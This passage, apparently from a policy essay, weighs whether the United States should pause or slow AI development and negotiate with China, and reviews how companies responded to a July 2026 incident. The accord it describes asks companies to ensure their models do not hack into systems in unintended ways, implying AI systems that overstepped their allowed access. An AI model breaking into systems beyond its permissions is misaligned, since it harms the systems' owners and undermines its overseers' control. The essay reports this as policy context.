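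The analysis suggests that the United States could tolerate a moderate slowdown, but not that it could slow down for many years. Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than any lead over China, so he thinks it requires an agreement with China. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing.

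Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. If a few extra months would help substantially, the United States could take them without asking China, and the objection about losing the race would be fairly weak. If researchers need ten years, neither a six-week delay nor a 90-day wait would be nearly enough, and getting that time would depend almost entirely on negotiations that have so far produced a dialogue and an unfinished channel.

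### Assumption 6 after the summer of 2026

The evidence for assumption 6, that visible danger brings coordination, is mixed. Danger clearly helped bring competitors together. Altman and Amodei both named the July incident as a reason to slow down, and the accord ten weeks later included a specific request that companies ensure their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Within days, OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise on evaluators. Bengio and colleagues had worried in 2023 that a response to AI's dangers might take decades, but these companies responded within months.

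But the assumption required joint rules, and the companies agreed only on voluntary supervision, not on a shared limit, a penalty or a date. The only delay with a published length was Anthropic's, and the pause Altman described was OpenAI's, so the most tangible restraint came from companies acting separately. The two governments responded with a dialogue while tightening or resisting chip restrictions, and Trump continued to describe AI as a race with a single winner.

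There were also causes other than danger. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and Trump may have been willing to talk because he thought he was winning. Like firms at intermediate risk in the Fudenberg and Koh models, the companies could either race or go more slowly. Many of their leaders say they would prefer to slow down together, but none yet has a good reason to expect that the others will.
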